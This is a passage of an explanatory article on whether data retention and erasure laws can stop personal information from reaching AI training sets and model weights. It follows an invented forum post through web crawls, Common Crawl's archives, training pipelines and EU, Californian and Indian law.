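# Can data retention law limit what future AI models learn about people?

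## How does information about a person reach an AI model?

Data retention law here means the rules that limit how long organisations may keep information about people and sometimes require them to delete it. The term can also refer to laws that require telephone and internet companies to store records of calls and traffic for the police, which are a separate subject.

AI models complicate deletion rules because they learn from copies. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns to produce text from trillions of words that people wrote for other purposes, and some of those words are about identifiable people. Data protection law tends to assume that a record either exists or does not. Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Short paper* that this assumption fails for a model, which contains learnt statistics instead of records.

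The law has three main tools. An erasure right lets a person require an organisation to delete data about them, subject to exceptions. A retention limit lets an organisation keep personal data only for as long as the purpose for holding it requires, or for a fixed period. A deletion order, which can be a binding order or a settlement, lets a regulator or court make an organisation delete data, models or both. In Europe, where the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, erasure requests go to the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data.

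### From page to crawl

Someone first publishes the information on a web page. A crawler, a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds, then copies that page along with many others. The resulting collection is called a web crawl. The least selective crawlers start from a short list of addresses and add every link they find. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, warns that whoever runs such a crawler may know little about the personal data it collects (*Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*, 2026, consultation draft).

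The best-known public crawl comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has been copying the web since 2007. Its November 2026 release holds 2.2 billion pages. Most of the pages it gathers each month are ones it has visited before. *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.10 billion pages, of which 479 million had addresses new to its crawls. Each release is a separate archive that anyone can download, so a forum post that stays online for ten years may appear in dozens of them.

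AI companies run their own crawlers. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the collection period for its crawled material as roughly March 2013 to May 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, both state that their crawlers respect robots.txt, a file that specifies which parts of a site crawlers may visit. The site's operator writes that file, and people who only post on the site have no control over it.

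### From crawl to training set

Raw crawls make poor training material because they are full of menus, advertisements and gibberish. Other people filter them into a training set, the collection of text or images from which a model learns. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes one such conversion in unusual detail. The team, working at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, took 96 Common Crawl snapshots and extracted the main text of each page. They removed adult sites on a blocklist, pages that a classifier scored below 0.65 for being in English, and pages that failed tests for quality and repetition. About 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) remained.

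The next step was deduplication, the removal of repeated copies of the same or nearly the same text. The method cuts each document into overlapping runs of five words and computes 112 numerical fingerprints from them, in 14 groups of eight. Two documents count as duplicates if all eight fingerprints agree in any one group. If two documents share a fraction *s* of their five-word runs, the chance of a match is 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴, which is about 77% for documents that are three-quarters alike and about 5% for documents that are half alike. A page that reprints somebody's post among a lot of other text will therefore usually not count as a duplicate.

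Penedo and colleagues first removed duplicates across all 96 Common Crawl snapshots. This stripped as much as 90% of the text from the oldest snapshots and left 4 trillion tokens, but test models trained on the result scored little better than models trained on text with all its duplicates. They then tried removing duplicates only within each snapshot, which left 20 trillion tokens and gave better scores. Further filters reduced the published dataset to 15 trillion tokens. They chose this method for its benchmark results, but it also affects privacy, because a page captured in forty snapshots can appear in the training set forty times, and a model is more likely to memorize repeated text.

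Filters for personal details cover only some kinds of information. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a language model trained partly on text from FineWeb's multilingual successor, notes that the FineWeb pipeline masks email addresses and public IP addresses, but names and phone numbers may remain. People can request removal through a form. The EDPB recommends filtering out anything with a recognisable format, including phone numbers, but a diagnosis has no such format. Even phone numbers are hard to identify, because other numbers can look the same to a pattern-matching program. The phone number counts in *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), which covered ten training collections, had to exclude book identifiers for this reason. The detectors in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) also check whether the area code exists and whether the surrounding text concerns part numbers,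 but their phone patterns cover only the United States and Canada.

The filtering also leaves in the kinds of page on which people discuss their health. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted a cleaned Common Crawl collection into 24 topics and 24 formats. One topic is health, and one format covers comment sections and discussion forums. Their 200-billion-token sample drew on some 18,500 sites with more than a thousand documents each, and on 14.7 million sites with fewer, which nobody reads through to see whom they mention.

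Images reach AI models by a similar route. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) audited a 0.1% sample of CommonPool, a dataset of 12.8 billion captioned images found through Common Crawl. They found passports, credit cards and birth certificates in the sample, and estimated that the full dataset includes at least 136,000 images of people's CVs. Users had downloaded CommonPool or its smaller subsets more than two million times. Hong and colleagues would rather have regulators focus on such datasets than on the models trained on them.

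### From training set to weights, and to later models

Training uses text to set a model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program takes the probability *p* that the model gave to the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce −log *p*. Over trillions of tokens, this produces a model that has learned grammar, facts and the exact wording of some passages in the training set. Storing particular training data in the weights is called memorization, and getting the model to output that data is called extraction.

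Anthropic says its models "do not store text like a database". This is true in the sense that the weights contain no row with a person's name on it, which also makes information hard to delete once a model is trained. According to *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), nobody can cleanly locate one training example in the weights and remove it. A developer can instead remove the example from the training set and train a new model, usually at great expense.

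After this first stage, developers refine the model with worked examples and human ratings. Once deployed, the model generates answers token by token from its weights. The product around it may include an output filter, which blocks certain answers without changing the weights. It may also include web search, which brings live pages into the conversation without further training.

Information then passes to later models in several ways. The simplest is for developers to reuse the training set. Anthropic states that it may use the same material again for newer versions, and it gives the needs of future versions as one reason for keeping data. A second model can also learn from the first one's outputs, which is called distillation when the aim is to transfer the older model's abilities. OpenAI used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to write some of the training text for GPT-6 Astra. It is unknown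 whether that text carried over any personal details. Developers can also adapt an existing model's weights. OpenAI says it did not build GPT-6 Astra this way, but the practice is common. Graßhoff and colleagues call the resulting models "models in the dark" because the people whose data they may carry rarely know that the models exist.

### Other ways in

Web pages are the largest source of training data for most language models, but not the only one. EU law requires makers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The official template for this summary covers public datasets, private datasets, scraped data, user data and synthetic data (text or images that a model generated), according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. OpenAI declares all five for GPT-6 Astra.

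User data includes conversations with ChatGPT and with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, subject to each user's settings. People type in facts about relatives, patients and colleagues as well as themselves, so a chat log can contain information about someone who has never opened an account. The rules on how developers use chat data are not easy to find. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) examines the policies of six developers and reports that all six govern chat data through several related documents in addition to their main privacy policy. A company that runs a social network can also take its users' posts from its own servers, without a crawler.

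AI developers license private datasets from publishers and other partners, or get them from data brokers, firms that collect information and supply it to others. Little is publicly known about these datasets. OpenAI confirms that it obtained private datasets from third parties and describes them as covering "a diverse set of domains and contexts", but does not name the datasets. It also says that it filters training data to reduce personal information, but not how much remains.

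### One forum post and its copies

Joan Pell, an invented example, wrote on a patients' forum in 2016 that she had Crohn's disease. She asked whether anyone nearby could recommend a specialist and left her full name and phone number. Two other sites later copied the post. One mirrors whole forum threads to carry advertisements, and the other quotes her post in a long page of questions about the illness. She has now asked the forum to delete the original post.

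Posts of this kind exist in great numbers. For *De-Health* (2019), researchers spent about four months of 2015 collecting material from two American health sites, and came away with roughly 5.2 million posts about diseases and medicines by some 478,000 registered users. If the forum grants Joan's request, copies may still remain in all of these places:

| Place | Who holds it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
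| Forum backups | The forum | The original post |
| The two copying sites | Their operators | The post, whole or within a longer page |
| Web crawls | Common Crawl, AI companies | One capture for each visit to each site |
| Training sets | Dataset makers and everyone who downloaded a copy | The filtered text, perhaps many times over |
| Brokers' and licensed datasets | Brokers and their customers | Her number, matched with other details |
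| Chat logs | AI companies | The post, if anyone pasted it into a chatbot |
| Weights | The developer, and anyone with a copy of the model | No record as such, but possibly memorized text |
| Synthetic text and derived models | The same developer or others | Whatever an earlier model passed on |

Joan cannot count on one request to reach every row. The GDPR requires controllers to pass requests on in some circumstances, but in the EDPB's view, a company that scrapes data and a company that later trains on it are, in principle, each responsible for their own processing, so Joan may have to find and ask each one separately. Hong and colleagues describe a real person who found their own medical records in LAION-5B, a set of five billion captioned images that its makers distributed as a list of links. One of the makers replied that the website hosting the pictures was responsible.

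### What deletion could achieve

Even a request that succeeds may not give Joan what she wants, because deletion can mean three things.

- The data is gone from storage: no backup, crawl, chat log or training set contains the post.
- The model cannot reproduce it: no prompt leads the model to output her number or her diagnosis from memorized text.
- The model cannot work it out: it also cannot arrive at these facts by inference from other material.

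A developer can achieve any one of these without achieving the others. Deleting the post from the training set today doesn't change the weights of a model trained last year. An output filter stops the model from giving out Joan's number, but the number stays in the training set and can be used to train the next model. Companies' own procedures can steer people towards outputs. Anthropic, for example, asks anyone worried about personal data in Claude's answers for details such as the prompt and a screenshot of the response. Joan could supply those only if she had already seen the model reveal her data.

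Retraining does not guarantee that the information is removed either. *Position* (2026), a paper on the loose use of the word "unlearning", defines the benchmark as a model trained without the data to be forgotten. Such a model may still produce similar outputs if the same information survives elsewhere in the training set. If only the forum's copy of Joan's post is removed, a model trained from scratch can still learn her number from the two copies on other sites.

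The EDPB treats inference as a separate risk from memorization, and Joan's phone number and illness show why. Her phone number is close to arbitrary, so a model that was not trained on it and has no search tool can only guess. But a model might be able to infer her illness, because people with Crohn's disease write about their diets, drugs and hospital appointments, and Joan may have left years of such remarks under the same name without ever repeating the diagnosis.

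## What must be deleted under the law, and what is exempt?

Whether anyone has to delete Joan's post depends mostly on where she lives, who holds the copy and what they use it for. Suppose first that she lives in the EU. The GDPR defines personal data as any information about an identified or identifiable person, with no exception for information that is already public. Her post is therefore personal data on the forum, on the two sites that copied it and in every web crawl that captured it.

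### How long an organisation may keep data

The GDPR's general retention limit, called "storage limitation" in Article 5(1)(e), depends on why the data is kept and sets no fixed period. The controller defines the purpose, works out how long that purpose requires the data, and must be able to justify the answer to a regulator. Sometimes another law sets the period, as when tax rules specify how long a shop must keep its invoices.

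Deletion is harder to require for training sets, because a developer that keeps scraped text to train each new model always has a purpose for keeping it. Article 5 also requires purposes to be specific, so a regulator could object that "training AI" is too vague a reason to keep a post about Crohn's disease for ten years. But the regulator would have to argue this case by case, whereas a fixed retention period would expire on its own.

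The limit applies only to data that identifies people, so a controller can anonymise a record and keep what is left. It may also store identifiable data for longer if it uses the data solely for archiving in the public interest, for scientific or historical research, or for statistics. Still, a retention limit's big advantage for Joan is that it applies even if nobody complains, since she can't send requests to companies she has never heard of.

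### When a person can demand erasure

Article 17, headed *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)*, sets conditions for Joan's request. At least one of these grounds must apply:

- The controller no longer needs the data for its purpose.
- She withdraws her consent, and the controller has no other legal basis for using the data.
- She objects, and the controller has no overriding reason to continue. If it uses the data for direct marketing, her objection is enough.
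- The controller processed the data unlawfully.
- EU or national law requires the controller to erase the data.
- An online service collected the data from a child on the basis of consent.

Her simplest case is against the forum. If it published her post based on her consent, she can withdraw that consent at any time.

An AI developer that scraped the post never asked for Joan's consent. Developers usually rely on "legitimate interests", a legal basis that applies when an organisation has a genuine interest and needs the data to pursue it, unless the interests of the people concerned override its own. Joan would then object under Article 21, giving reasons based on her own situation. The developer must stop using the data unless it can show compelling grounds that override hers. The post shows her full name next to a diagnosis, which seems a good reason to object, and the developer would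 struggle to show that a model trained on trillions of words needs one forum post.

Joan could also argue that the developer acted unlawfully from the start, because Article 9 prohibits the use of health data unless an exception applies. One exception covers data that the person has "manifestly made public", and Joan posted under her own name on an open forum. She could reply that she was talking to other patients and never meant to publish her diagnosis to the world, and either side might win that argument.

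### Passing the request on

If the forum has to erase the post, Article 17(2) also requires it to take reasonable steps, given the available technology and the cost, to tell other controllers using the data that Joan wants them to erase links and copies. This duty applies because the forum made the data public. Under Article 19, the forum must also notify everyone to whom it disclosed the data about the erasure, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)* explains that the forum must tell Joan who these recipients are if she asks.

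The EU's Court of Justice considered these duties in *Proximus* (2022). A Belgian telephone subscriber had asked Proximus, which published directories, to stop listing him. Proximus did, but an update from his telephone company restored the listing. The court held that a regulator could require Proximus to pass on his withdrawal of consent to the telephone company and to the other directories it had supplied. The regulator could also require it to inform search engines.

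Joan's forum knows much less than Proximus, which knew its supplier and its customers. The forum may be able to tell from its server logs that Common Crawl's crawler visited, but not who later downloaded the archive. Article 17(2) is also only a duty to inform, so a company that receives the message still decides for itself whether it has to erase its copy. If Joan thinks it has decided wrongly, she must complain or sue.

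### The exceptions

Article 17(3) lets a controller refuse to erase data it needs for one of five reasons: freedom of expression and information, a legal obligation or public task, public health, archiving or research, and legal claims. The last can apply when a company is being sued and has to keep evidence.

Freedom of expression mainly protects publishers. A newspaper that had reported on Joan could often keep the article, after weighing its value to the public against the harm to her. The site that mirrors forum threads to carry advertisements has a much weaker claim.

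The exception for archiving and research matters more for web crawls and training sets. It covers archiving in the public interest, scientific or historical research, and statistics, but only where erasure would probably make the work impossible or seriously impair it. The GDPR's introductory recitals describe public-interest archives as bodies with a legal obligation to preserve records. A national library easily fits that description, but a crawler's operator fits it less well because no law requires it to collect anything. The recitals treat scientific research as a broad category that includes privately funded work, so an AI company could try to rely on the research exception.

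Even then, the company would have to explain how losing Joan's post would seriously impair its research. Removing one post from a training set of trillions of words would not do that. The company might have a better argument if it received a million requests, or if it had already published results that other researchers needed the original data to check. Article 89 also requires safeguards. Researchers must collect no more than they need, which probably rules out Joan's phone number, and they must use data that identifies nobody if they can do the work with it.

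### When the holder cannot identify the person

A developer might answer that it does not know which data is Joan's. Under Article 11, a controller whose purposes do not require it to identify people need not collect extra information about them just to handle their requests. If the controller can show that it cannot identify Joan, her right to erasure does not apply unless she supplies information that makes identification possible.

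This suits AI training quite well, since a developer generally wants the text and doesn't care who wrote it. But Joan can supply the address of the page, her name and the exact wording of her post, and a company that has already filtered and deduplicated a training set should be able to search it for a sentence. Article 11 would be a better defence if she had posted under a nickname and could no longer prove that the account was hers. In either case, she has to give the company more information about herself to get her data deleted.

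### Why delisting leaves the page in place

The best-known European case on deletion left the original page online. In 1998, the Spanish newspaper *La Vanguardia* printed two notices about an auction of property to recover Mario Costeja González's social security debts. Years later, a Google search for his name brought up the notices in the paper's online archive. He complained to the Spanish data protection authority. It rejected his complaint against the newspaper, which had printed the notices on a ministry's orders, but upheld the one against Google.

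In *Google Spain* (2014), the Court of Justice held that Google was a controller in its own right. It reasoned that searching someone's name gathers scattered pages into a profile, which can intrude on the person's life more than any single page. A search engine may therefore have to remove a link from the results for a person's name even if the page itself is lawful, unless the public has an overriding interest in finding it, for instance because the person has a role in public life. The case predates the GDPR. People now often request delisting by objecting under Article 21 of the GDPR and then relying on the matching ground in Article 17, according to the law firm CMS.

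Delisting affects only searches for a person's name. The page stays online at the same address, a search for other words may still find it, and crawlers can reach it through links. If Joan persuaded Google to delist her post, that alone would not keep it out of any training set.

But the court also treated Google's use of the page as separate from the newspaper's, with its own effects on the person. Joan can make the same argument to a company that runs a web crawl or holds a training set. She does not have to win against the forum first, and the company can't simply reply that the forum published the post lawfully.

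### What regulators found when they checked

During 2025, 32 European data protection authorities investigated how organisations handle erasure requests. Nine of them opened or continued formal investigations, and the other 23 gathered facts. The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) combines their results. The authorities contacted 7,943 controllers, and 764 responded. More than half of the respondents were public bodies, and the report's list of sectors has no separate category for AI developers, so the results are better evidence about public bodies such as town halls and hospitals than about companies that train models.

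Most of the controllers had received no erasure requests in the previous two years. Those that did get requests tended to reject either very few or more than half. Authorities that took enforcement action found the refusals generally justified. Almost two thirds of the participating authorities rated compliance as "average".

The problems that the EDPB describes would be worse in a training set than in an ordinary database:

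- **Retention periods.** Some controllers, especially small ones, did not know how long they should keep data. One took the longest period that applied to any of its activities and used it for all of them.
- **Backups.** Half of the authorities had concerns about backups. Many controllers left them out of erasure requests without giving a reason, and some just waited for a newer backup to overwrite the old one. The EDPB accepts that editing a backup is not always advisable, but says that organisations should then keep track of requests and apply them again to any system they restore.
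- **Anonymisation in place of deletion.** Many controllers anonymised data instead of erasing it, and some did this badly. They replaced names with codes or masked part of a record, which does not count as erasure.

Some newspapers and similar outlets refused requests by citing freedom of expression, but had no record of weighing it against the person's interests. One controller believed that personal data in emails was automatically out of scope.

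An AI company with archived copies of its training sets faces the same problem as an organisation with old backups. If it deletes Joan's post from the current version but later returns to an older one, it needs a list of past deletion requests so it can apply them again. Masking can also leave identifying details in a training set. If the company removes Joan's name, her post still contains her phone number, and if it removes both, the post may still mention her town, age and doctor.

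### If Joan lived in California

In the United States, most deletion rights come from state law. California's main privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), lets residents ask a business to delete their personal information. According to a bill analysis from the California Legislature, the business must also pass the request to its service providers and contractors, and must notify third parties to which it sold or shared the information unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

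Until the end of 2026, this right covers only information that the business collected from the person. A company that bought Joan's details from a broker can keep them even if she asks it to delete everything. A new law, SB 923, extends the right to information from other sources from 1 January 2027. *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026), published by the state's privacy regulator, CalPrivacy, explains that the law also allows a business to keep a suppression list, a record of people whose data it should delete again if the data arrives from another source. Such a list could have helped the Belgian subscriber in *Proximus*, and it would suit AI companies that crawl the same sites every month.

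SB 923 will probably not help Joan with her forum post, because the CCPA's definition of personal information excludes much publicly available information. The exclusion covers government records, information from widely distributed media, and anything that a business reasonably believes the person lawfully made available to the general public. It also covers information that someone else passed on after the person disclosed it without restricting it to a specific audience. A post under a full name on an open forum looks like a clear example of excluded information. If the forum had admitted only registered patients, Joan could argue that she had restricted her audience.

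The CCPA also applies only to businesses that meet certain thresholds, such as a minimum annual revenue. A small patients' forum may fall below them, and the law generally doesn't cover nonprofits such as Common Crawl.

California law mentions AI more explicitly than the law in most places. Under AB 1008, a 2024 amendment, personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems that can output it. Information therefore does not stop being personal merely because it is inside a model. The amendment does not explain how to delete information from a model, and it keeps the exclusion for public information. If Joan's post was not personal information on the forum, it does not become personal information when a model memorizes it. In Europe, there is a dispute over whether a model's weights can count as personal data.

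### One request to every data broker

Most people do not know which data brokers hold information about them, so California's Delete Act of 2023 lets people send a single deletion request to every registered broker through a state website, the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP). The site opened to the public in January 2026, and brokers had to begin processing requests on 1 August. They must check it at least every 45 days and delete any new data they have collected about anyone who has made a request. A GDPR erasure request, by contrast, goes to one controller and covers only the data it holds at the time.

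More than 600 brokers receive the requests, according to *California's Privacy Delete Button* (Jackson, 2026). In July, before the brokers had to act, more than 300,000 people were waiting for deletion, according to ABC7's *California's Delete Act forces brokers to erase personal data starting Aug. 1* (2026). *California privacy agency director Kemp to leave after two-year tenure* (Smalley, 2026) reported that by 24 November the figure was over 600,000, with an average of more than 200 deletions each. That comes to at least 120 million deletions in under four months.

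These numbers are based on what the brokers report. Tobin (2026), in *What the Count Counts*, points out that in October CalPrivacy described almost 100 million profiles as "reported deleted". Brokers' other reports to the agency have not always been accurate. In *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026), CalPrivacy warns brokers that its enforcement staff have found errors in the annual registrations, and that each day an error stays in the public registry can cost $200.

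Brokers must state in those registrations whether they shared or sold data to developers of generative AI in the past year, so Joan could use the registry to find out which ones had. But deleting her data at a broker does not undo an earlier sale. The Delete Act requires brokers to pass the deletion instruction to their service providers and contractors, while a developer that has bought the data is a separate business with its own copy. A developer that trains on data it scraped from the web and does not sell that data probably does not count as a broker.

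Like the CCPA, the Delete Act excludes public information, so brokers may keep details from sources such as voter rolls. It also exempts some data that other laws regulate, including certain credit and medical records. The Act might remove Joan's phone number from a marketing file, but it would not remove her forum post.

### A different rule for public data in India

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 does not apply to personal data that the person made public, or that someone else published because the law required it. The Act gives the example of a person who reveals personal data on social media while blogging about her views. Joan's post is almost the same case, so an AI company could scrape it and train on it without having any obligations to her under the Act.

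The result depends on who published the information. If Joan's cousin had written about her illness without any legal duty to do so, the exemption would not apply. A crawler can't distinguish the two cases, since both posts appear to be text about Joan Pell. The Act also does not specify whether the exemption still applies after Joan deletes her post. One could argue that it should end when the information is no longer public, or that it continues because she once made it public.

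Even where the Act applies, its erasure right mainly covers data that people provided with their consent, which few scraped datasets contain. India's November 2025 rules delay most of the Act's duties for 18 months.

### The EU's plan to change the rules

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The GDPR's existing rules apply for now. National governments, in the Council of the EU, agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and only then can the institutions negotiate a final text. That date may slip, because *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Stroebele Romero, 2026)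 described the groups in Parliament as still far apart in early October.

The Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data so that information would not count as personal data for an organisation with no reasonable means of identifying the person, even if another organisation could. The case for this is that a company holding coded records without the key poses less risk and should not carry the same duties as the company that has it. The change would also give businesses more certainty about data they receive from others. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, who heads the authority that supervises the EU's own institutions, objected that it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". Governments also opposed the change, and the Council's position keeps the current definition, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

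The narrower definition would have made little difference to Joan's post, which contains her name, but it would have mattered more for posts under nicknames and chat logs with the account details removed. At present, a developer that cannot identify the writer can use Article 11 to refuse an erasure request, but the data is still personal and the retention limit still applies. Under the Commission's definition, the developer could have argued that the GDPR did not cover the data.

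The Council took the opposite course on AI training. In April it still opposed an article on this, and Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* treated the matter as closed. By October governments had accepted a version of the article, now numbered 88bis, which would allow organisations to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interests, without asking for consent. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) points out that many developers already rely on this basis, although its legality is disputed, so the article would write an existing practice into law. Supporters welcome this because companies would no longer have to guess whether regulators in different countries will accept their reasoning. The Irish government, which led the Council's negotiations, argued that the package as a whole would cut compliance costs and keep privacy standards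 high.

The Austrian privacy group noyb reads the article very differently. Its *EU Member States approve “digital expropriation” of Europeans for AI companies* argues that companies would no longer have to show that their interests outweigh those of the people concerned, because the law would assume it. It also argues that the largest American firms would gain most, since they hold decades of messages and posts. The two sides disagree about whether a developer would still have to justify each use of personal data or could simply cite the article. If regulators and courts adopted noyb's reading, Joan would find it much harder to claim that a developer had scraped her post unlawfully, and would lose one of her better grounds for erasure.

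Joan could still object under Article 21, so noyb's claim that companies could use personal data with "virtually no restrictions" seems too strong. The Commission's original text would have given people an unconditional right to object to AI training, but the Council's version refers only to the existing right. Under that right, Joan must give reasons, and the developer can refuse on compelling grounds.

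The Commission also proposed a special rule for sensitive data, such as Joan's diagnosis, that ends up in a training set or model despite efforts to keep it out. Developers would have to remove the data once they found it. If removal took disproportionate effort, they could instead prevent the data from appearing in the model's answers. That could mean filtering the model's output while the information stays in the weights. The Council's position also allows some use of sensitive data in AI training, with safeguards.

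### The rules side by side

| Rule | Whom it binds | Does it cover scraped public data? | Main exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR retention limit, Article 5(1)(e) | Controllers | Yes | Longer storage for public-interest archives, research and statistics |
| GDPR erasure right, Article 17(1) | Controllers that receive a request | Yes, if one of the grounds applies | Freedom of expression; research that erasure would seriously impair; people the controller cannot identify (Article 11) |
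| GDPR duties to inform others, Articles 17(2) and 19 | Controllers that published or disclosed the data | Yes, but they only have to pass on the request or notify recipients | Steps that are unreasonable, impossible or disproportionate |
| Delisting after *Google Spain* | Search engines | It removes links from searches for a name and leaves the page online | Overriding public interest |
| CCPA deletion right | For-profit businesses above certain thresholds | Often not | Publicly available information |
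| California's Delete Act | Registered data brokers | Often not | Publicly available information; data under some other laws |
| India's 2023 Act | Organisations that handle digital personal data | Not if the person made it public | Data published by the person or under a legal duty |
| Digital Omnibus, Article 88bis (proposed) | Organisations that develop or operate AI | Yes, and it would support their use of the data | Not an erasure rule; the right to object remains |

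## Does deleting a web page remove its copies from crawls and training sets?

If the forum grants Joan's request, her post disappears from the live web and later crawls won't find it, but copies from earlier crawls remain. Nothing notifies the people who hold those copies when the page disappears, so someone has to ask each of them to delete the post, and whether they do depends partly on how they store their copies.

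### How Common Crawl stores a page

Common Crawl keeps its captures in WARC files, a format that libraries also use to archive websites. Each download of a page becomes one record, which holds the address, the time of the visit and whatever the server sent. Common Crawl compresses each record separately and joins many thousands of them into a file of around a gigabyte. For each address, an index lists the file that contains the capture and the record's starting byte and length. Someone who wants a single page can look it up and fetch only those bytes.

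In *Setting the Record Straight*, Common Crawl's executive director, Rich Skrenta (2025), calls these files immutable and writes that the organisation cannot edit them after publication "without breaking their integrity". If it cut Joan's record out of the middle of a file, every later record would shift toward the start of the file, and the index would point to the wrong bytes. The file would also no longer match any checksum, a short code computed from its contents, that researchers had saved.

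These are good reasons to avoid editing, but they don't make it impossible. Common Crawl could replace Joan's post with filler of the same length and upload the new file, so that every other record keeps its position. The News Media Alliance's *Letter to Common Crawl* (2026) points out that Common Crawl's terms of use reserve the right to remove any crawled content at any time. Common Crawl has also replaced data before. Sebastian Nagel, answering a researcher's question for the project in Hanna's *Datasheet, copyright, or privacy information for Common Crawl?* (2022), wrote that newer versions of some data replace older ones, though he did not specify which. Keeping the files unchanged is therefore largely a policy, and Common Crawl could make exceptions to it.

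According to Skrenta, when a publisher asks for removal, Common Crawl leaves the affected addresses out of later crawls and hides existing captures from its public search tools and indexes. The text remains in the old crawl files. Hiding an index entry makes it harder to look up one page, but a developer building a training set usually reads whole files and does not need the index. The developers of FineWeb-2, the multilingual dataset used for *EngGPT2*, extracted their text from Common Crawl's WARC files.

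The hidden entry also makes a removal hard to verify. A search for the address returns "no captures", but Skrenta acknowledges that this result reflects how the index is generated and doesn't show what Common Crawl stores.

### The publishers' requests

In November 2025, Alex Reisner investigated Common Crawl's removals for The Atlantic in *The Nonprofit Doing the AI Industry's Dirty Work*. The New York Times and the Danish Rights Alliance, which represents publishers and other rights holders in Denmark, had both asked Common Crawl to remove their material. In response to such requests, Common Crawl had reported that removal was 50%, then 70%, then 80% complete. Reisner searched the archive and still found many of the articles. He also saw no sign in the storage system's change logs that anyone had modified a content file since 2016.

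Skrenta denied that Common Crawl had lied to publishers. He wrote that Common Crawl responds promptly, starts a removal process that "reflects the technical design of our dataset", and has never described the work as instantaneous or complete. His explanation fits the unchanged files but is hard to reconcile with the percentages. If Common Crawl does not edit its files, "80%" cannot mean that 80% of the articles had been removed from them. It might have referred to index entries, but a publisher is unlikely to have read it that way.

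He also defends the archive as a shared historical record that the public can use to hold people to account. Common Crawl curates as little as possible so that researchers can do more with the data, which is why it leaves hate speech in the archive (Mozilla Foundation, 2024). An archive that people could edit whenever it embarrassed them would be less useful to historians. That is a good argument for keeping a minister's old campaign page, but it does little to justify keeping Joan's phone number.

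In April 2026, the News Media Alliance, a trade body for American publishers, asked Common Crawl to remove publishers' content quickly on request and to prohibit the use of its archive for AI. The Alliance wrote that some of its members had sent removal requests more than two and a half years earlier without success. Bloomberg Law's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026) reported that twenty publishers, including CNN and NBC, had joined the effort.

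A second trade body, Digital Content Next, sent a cease-and-desist letter in June. It alleged that Common Crawl had sometimes confirmed it was complying with instructions, then said after long delays that the cost of overcoming technical problems prevented it from doing so. Skrenta declined to comment on that letter, according to *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026). Both senders have money at stake, but their complaint that old articles remain in the archive matches what Reisner found there.

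Since September 2025, Common Crawl has also published a registry of the legal opt-out requests it receives, to alert people who use its data (Common Crawl, 2025). Tobitt reports that the News Media Alliance's entry alone covers more than 900 news sites. Developers can use the registry to filter their own copies of the archive, but the alliance complains that the registry page has no instruction to leave out the listed material.

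### What one person can expect

These publishers made copyright requests covering whole websites, and they had lawyers and a trade press to publicise the results. Joan has one post and no trade body, but her request would take much less work to grant. A large newspaper's articles are spread over a great many files, whereas forty captures of Joan's post would occupy at most forty. There may be fewer, because Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes each crawl as a sample that seldom includes an entire website. The work involved would therefore be a poor reason to refuse her.

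Under Common Crawl's *Privacy Policy* (2025), Joan must email the full address of every page that contains her data, or Common Crawl will not process her request. Common Crawl promises "reasonable efforts" to find the data, but the policy does not commit it to removing anything from the WARC files. It may ask her to prove her identity, and it may keep the data for "legitimate business purposes" or decline a request that requires disproportionate technical effort.

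Joan has to give full addresses, so she should save the post's address before she asks the forum to delete it. She may not be able to find it afterward. She also has to find the two copies on other sites herself.

If Common Crawl refused, compelling it might be difficult. It is based in California, whose privacy law generally does not cover nonprofits. Hong and colleagues explain that the GDPR covers an organisation with no EU establishment only if it offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour. Joan could argue that copying a forum month after month amounts to monitoring its members, but Common Crawl could answer that it collects pages regardless of who wrote them.

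Joan might do better to make the same argument as the publishers, since she probably owns the copyright in what she wrote. But copyright protects her wording and not the facts, so it wouldn't cover a page that reported her diagnosis in other words. The public registry could also draw attention to her post. If Common Crawl listed her request there with the post's address, any user of the archive could see where to look.

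Besides Common Crawl, she would have to approach the Internet Archive, whose Wayback Machine saves web pages so that people can read old versions of them. Its copies can also end up in training sets, and major news outlets have begun blocking it for that reason (Lozo, 2026, *News outlets like NYT and USA Today are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine*).

### How old text gets into new training sets

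A developer that uses only recent crawls can still collect Joan's post, because those crawls can contain old copies of web pages. Cheng, Marone and colleagues found evidence of this in *Dated Data* (2024). They measured how well language models predicted successive monthly versions of frequently edited Wikipedia articles. A model trained mostly on the 2019 version of an article should assign that version a higher probability than the 2022 version. For several models, the best-predicted version was much older than the stated cutoff date of the training data.

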